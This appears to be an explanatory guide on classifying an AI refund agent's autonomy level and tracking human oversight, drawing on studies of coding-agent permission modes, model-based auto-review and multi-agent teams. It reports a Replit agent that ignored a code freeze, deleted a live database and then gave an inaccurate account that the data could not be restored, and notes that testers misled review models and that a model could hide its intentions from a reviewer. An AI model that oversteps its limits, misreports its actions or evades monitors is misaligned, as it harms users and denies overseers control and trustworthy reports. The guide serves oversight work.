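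Two contributors picked at random gave a task the same rating about 53% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all 99 ratings is about 0.31. Contributors may have disagreed partly because they had used the agents for different parts of a task. The same could happen in the shop if one assessor has watched the agent handle simple returns and another has seen only disputed ones. The paper concludes that it is better to describe autonomy for each task than to assign one level to the whole workflow.

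Surgical robots have been on the market longer than AI agents, but research on them doesn't fill the gap. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They put 42 at Level 1 (the surgeon is in continuous control), four at Level 2, and three at Level 3 (the robot can plan a procedure for a particular patient). They wanted to identify trends, so they didn't need to test whether other assessors would choose the same levels.

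The FDA's terminology suggests that some would not. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to emphasise that the devices it has cleared have no autonomy and need a surgeon's direct and continuous control. Yet one of the Level 3 robots mills bone automatically while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues also found three robots whose manufacturers advertised machine-learning features that didn't appear in the FDA's summary documents, so an assessor's answer could depend on which document they read.

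### The refund agent's level

The shop's refund agent resolves customer service tickets independently and also makes payments, so it resembles two published examples with different levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* puts most agents that resolve customer service tickets independently at user-role Level 5, and most agents that make payments at Level 3.

The payment example is also hard to reconcile with the framework's scoring rules. It gets 1 out of 3 for authority to act, which is the score for agents that only read or advise, but under the rules full authority to carry out transactions scores 3. The framework lists subjective scoring as one of its main limitations.

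A better approach is for the provider and the shop to agree on a few tests, as Choudhuri and colleagues did for their survey, and apply them to each task-action pair in order until one fits:

1. If the agent acts only when a person asks it to or approves the step, it is at Level 1.
2. If a person can edit its work directly or take over, it is at Level 2.
3. If it waits for a person's comments on its plan, it is at Level 3.
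4. If it must stop for approval before some of its actions, it is at Level 4.
5. If none of these applies and a person can switch it off, it is at Level 5.

These tests are cruder than the descriptions by Feng and colleagues, in which a user may also be able to take over at Level 3. The tests would also let the shop lower its level by adding an edit button that nobody uses, so the assessor should check the logs for signs of use. But two people who apply the tests to the same evidence should usually get the same answer.

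The table applies them to the shop's four functions. The monthly totals are invented.

| Function | Actions in a month | Evidence | User-role Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | 10,000 | The agent starts by itself; staff can read the log and switch it off | 5 |
| Drafting emails | 1,200 | The agent starts a draft when a customer writes; staff edit and send it | 2 |
| Refunds by day | 1,000 | An employee approves or rejects flagged refunds but can't edit them | 4 |
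| Refunds at night | 200 | A second AI model approves or rejects flagged refunds | 4 if an AI may approve; otherwise 5 |

The emails would be at Level 1 if the agent waited for staff to request each draft. If the shop had no way to switch off the part that reads orders, none of the tests would fit, and the assessor should report a missing control instead of choosing the nearest level.

How the night refunds are classified depends on the fourth test, which doesn't specify who gives the approval. The user-role scale doesn't either, so the provider and the shop have to agree on who gives it before they classify anything.

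The level of daytime refunds also depends on how finely the shop divides its tasks. In the earlier example, an employee reviewed 316 of the 1,000 refunds, and the agent paid the other 684 without prior review. If all daytime refunds count as one function, that function is at Level 4. If the shop treated unflagged refunds as a separate function, that function would be at Level 5, although the agent would work as before. The provider therefore has to name the functions as well as the level.

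### Whether the shop stays "up to Level 4"

Suppose the provider's claim holds "up to user-role Level 4" with no further conditions. Whether the shop complies depends on how it combines the levels of the four functions and on whether an AI may approve refunds.

| Which level counts | If an AI may approve | If only a person may approve |
|---|---|---|
| The highest of the four functions | 5: the shop doesn't comply | 5: the shop doesn't comply |
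| The higher of the two refund functions | 4: it complies | 5: it doesn't comply |
| The commonest among the four functions | 4: it complies | 5: it doesn't comply |
| The commonest among all logged actions | 5: it doesn't comply | 5: it doesn't comply |
| The level of each function separately | The claim covers everything except reading orders | The claim covers only emails and daytime refunds |

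Taking the highest level is the most cautious choice, and the TrustX framework treats its risk scores in much the same way. But under this rule the shop fails because its agent reads orders without approval, which is the least dangerous thing the agent does. The shop could pass by making staff approve each order the agent reads, but this would take up their time and do little to make the refunds safer.

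The most common level can hide a dangerous function behind a harmless one. It also depends on whether the shop counts actions or functions. Order readings are only one of the four functions, but they make up 81% of the logged actions, so their level is the most common if every action counts equally. An average can also hide dangerous functions. If only a person may approve, the four functions have levels 5, 2, 4 and 5, which average 4. The shop would then meet a limit of 4 even though two of its functions are at level 5.

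Classifying each function separately is best for a safety claim because it shows the shop which parts of its deployment the guarantee covers and which need other evidence. The provider can test order reading at Level 5, or exclude it from the claim, without affecting the guarantee for daytime refunds.

The night refunds would still need a decision. The full contract described earlier requires an employee's approval, which would put them at Level 4, like the refunds paid during the day.

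### A checklist for the integrator

1. Ask the provider which version of the scale it uses, which functions its limit applies to and whether an AI may give approval.
2. List every action the agent's tools and permissions allow, including any it hasn't yet taken, and classify each task-action pair separately.
3. Find the setting that decides who approves each action, including at night and when the usual approver is away.
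4. In a test system, reject one request and leave another unanswered. Confirm that neither action goes ahead.
5. Switch the agent off in the middle of a task and check that it stops.
6. Search the whole log for actions that lacked a required approval, and compare the log with a record from another system, such as the payment company's statement.
7. Confirm that people and AI models use separate accounts to approve actions.
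8. Have two people classify the deployment without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, treat the function as being at the higher level until the provider confirms in writing which is right.
9. Keep the result with its date, the software versions and the evidence for each level.

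## How a deployment's level changes after release

A deployment can stop conforming without any change to the model. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts at user-role Level 4 in January, with an employee approving every flagged refund. In March the employee, tired of approving the same requests, tells the system to stop asking about returned socks. In June a software update starts sending approval requests to a second AI model by default. By July a person approves almost none of the flagged refunds, although the agent's model has not changed.

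### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions from two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, covers more kinds of work, but there the researchers could study only single tool calls, which they couldn't join into sessions. For privacy, Claude classified the data and the researchers didn't read it.

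At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

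The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. The study couldn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

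These trends may not apply to the shop. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early. Claude Code users mostly write software, which they can test before releasing it, while a refund is harder to check and reverse. The API data, which include more kinds of work, show human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Human involvement may also fall at the shop if it gradually gives its agent harder cases.

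### Approving in advance and interrupting often

A user who approves everything in advance but often interrupts to correct the agent behaves more like a consultant or collaborator (user-role Level 3 or 2) while they are watching. They aren't an approver, because the agent never has to wait for them, or an observer, because an observer can only read the logs or switch the agent off. When they stop watching, the agent is at Level 5, even though its settings haven't changed.

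The study doesn't show how common such users are. Anthropic reports automatic approvals and interruptions separately, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve in advance. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The 70% figure suggests that the user is a collaborator, even in sessions where the approval settings suggest an observer. Each instruction from an expert also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so an employee who becomes better at directing an agent may see a smaller share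 of its individual actions.

Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, and thinks the important thing is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That approach is reasonable for code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version. But the refund agent can pay a customer in a second, before anyone could intervene, so the shop still needs to require approval before the payment.

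### Permission modes on the user-role scale

Coding agents let users choose how much to approve. The settings below come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The levels are approximate and are based only on who approves plans and actions.

| Product and setting | What the agent can do without asking the user | Nearest user-role Level |
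|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Read files | 1 if the user plans the work; 4 if the agent does |
| Claude Code: Plan | Explore the code and write a plan, but not edit the code until the user approves | 3 |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands | 4 |
| Claude Code: Auto | Take actions that pass automated checks, including review by a second model | 4 if an AI may approve; otherwise 5 |
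| Claude Code: Don't ask | Use only tools approved in advance | 5 |
| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Almost anything | 5 |
| Codex: `untrusted` | Run commands from a trusted set | 4 |
| Codex: `on-request`, reviewed by the user | Work inside the sandbox | 4 |
| Codex: `on-request`, reviewed by a model | Work inside the sandbox, and leave it if the reviewer agrees | 4 if an AI may approve; otherwise 5 |
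| Codex: `never` | Anything the sandbox allows | 5 |

"Don't ask" and "Bypass permissions" are both at Level 5 because the agent doesn't wait for anyone, but "Don't ask" can restrict the agent to a few harmless tools. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for agency and autonomy. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can do (agency), and the approval policy determines when it must ask (autonomy).

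Changing one setting can move a deployment to another level. In Codex, switching `approvals_reviewer` from `user` to `auto_review` means a model reviews approval requests instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and the approval policy stay the same, so an organization that recorded only those two settings would miss the change.

In Claude Code, a user can change the mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab. When the agent asks to run a command, the user may see the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves that command and lets the second model review later ones. Any helper agents that the agent has started inherit its mode if that mode is Accept edits, Auto or Bypass permissions, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

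The provider can also change the default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made Auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, except where the user had chosen another default. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed Auto as the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A company that had never changed the setting could therefore move from human approval to approval by a model when it updated the software. Administrators can choose a different default, but staff can still switch to Auto unless an administrator disables it.

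### When a model takes over approvals

Providers have replaced human approvers partly because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. But many users also avoided requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in Bypass permissions, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

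*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a model to review Codex's actions. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three, so the user makes three decisions instead of 720.

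A model may be a better reviewer than a person. OpenAI's model stopped 90.3% of actions in a synthetic test of overeager behaviour, such as irreversible operations the user hadn't intended. In Anthropic's experiment, the model blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. However, the testers worked on an artificial project and might have been more careful with their own code. Both companies were evaluating their own products.

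If the shop's second model caught 89% of the wrong refunds it saw, the shop would still pay about 5.8 wrong refunds in 1,000, because the shop's rule doesn't flag them all. That is over the contract's limit of 5, and the contract requires an employee's approval in any case.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security. Testers misled it into approving commands. It also reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can miss harmful actions inside. A model that hides its intentions could also make a request look harmless.

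Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions required software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and limiting the cost.

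With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gaps for two weaker models were only about 1 and 5 points. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A provider therefore can't use a team's results on one task to predict its safety on another.

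Agents in teams tended to keep to their own parts of the work. They were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, notice harmful results and try to fix them. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had taken these steps. In the recommender task, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

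Agents that reviewed each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their reviewers judged pieces of software instead of deciding whether to allow a single action.

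The shop could create a similar problem by splitting its refund agent into one that reads the order, one that calculates the refund and one that pays it. Each might rely on another to check the return date. The user-role Level would not change if the same employee still approved the flagged refunds, but the provider's tests of a single agent would not cover three agents working together.

### Instructions and permissions

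In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly describes the loss as permanent.

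Lemkin's instructions made him the approver, at user-role Level 4, but the software didn't enforce that role. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database while it was developing the application. It later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no data. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the shop can see that the access was too broad without knowing the cause.

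Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and work on a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the live one. An agent that ignored a freeze would normally damage only the development data.

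Claude Code has both kinds of limit. If a user in Auto mode writes "don't push" (don't upload code), the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block uploads. The model rereads the instruction in the conversation before each decision because the software doesn't store it as a rule, so the instruction may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny rule", which blocks matching actions in every mode.

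Even a deny rule may miss a command written in an unexpected form. The refund contract is safer because the payment tool enforces the limit. A provider can only test how often the agent obeys an instruction to ask first, but the tool blocks an unapproved flagged refund even if the agent ignores that instruction. An unapproved payment can happen only if the tool has a fault or someone changes its settings.

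For a safety claim, the shop should therefore use the highest level the agent's permissions allow. An agent that could pay every refund without approval would be at Level 5, even if it had always followed an instruction to ask first. Otherwise, the classification would depend on the behaviour that the provider is trying to guarantee.

### What to log and when to check again

According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the coding agent Claude Code can record whether an action was accepted or rejected, whether the decision came from a person or the settings, and how long the agent waited. It can also record each change of mode and what triggered it. Because the mode record covers only changes, an integrator should separately note the mode in which each session starts.

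The approval rate alone can be misleading because it can stay the same while people review fewer actions. When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again", the log shows one approval by a person, and later actions of the same kind count as decisions by the settings. Suppose the shop's employee reviews 316 of 1,000 refunds a month and approves 95% of those reviewed. If a new rule automates 200 of those reviews, the employee might still approve 95% of the remaining 116, but the share of refunds that a person judged would fall from about 32% to 12%.

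Osmani suggests other measures, including the time between interventions, the number of actions per instruction and the share of defects that escape review. OpenAI also tracks how often users override its reviewer. The table uses invented figures to apply these ideas to refunds.

| Signal | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A change of mode, approver or flagging rule | An update sends requests to a second model | Stop relying on the guarantee and classify the deployment again |
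| A new tool or additional agents | A separate agent starts calculating the refunds | Classify again and ask the provider whether its tests still apply |
| A fall in the share of refunds judged by a person | From 32% to 12% | Find the rule responsible and classify again |
| A flagged refund paid without approval | One payment has no matching approval | Stop payments and tell the provider |
| A rise in the share approved | From 95% to 98% | Test the employee with planted mistakes |
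| A fall in the time per approval | From 40 seconds to 4 | Test the employee with planted mistakes |
| Fewer questions from the agent or interruptions by staff | From 50 a month to 10 | Audit a sample of finished refunds |

A longer approval time may mean that the employee is being careful or that they have left their desk. An agent can ask fewer questions because it has improved or because a setting discourages it from asking. Claude Code's Auto mode, for example, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification.

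The number of rejected refunds normally varies somewhat from month to month. If the employee usually rejects 16 of 316 refunds a month, chance alone would produce 13 or fewer rejections in about 27% of months, but 8 or fewer in only about 2%. A fall to 8 is therefore a good reason for a new check, while checking after every small drop would waste time.

The shop should compare each month's figures with those from its original classification as well as with the previous month's. If the time per approval fell by 5% every month, an alarm set for a monthly drop of 20% would never go off, but after a year the employee would be spending 46% less time on each refund.
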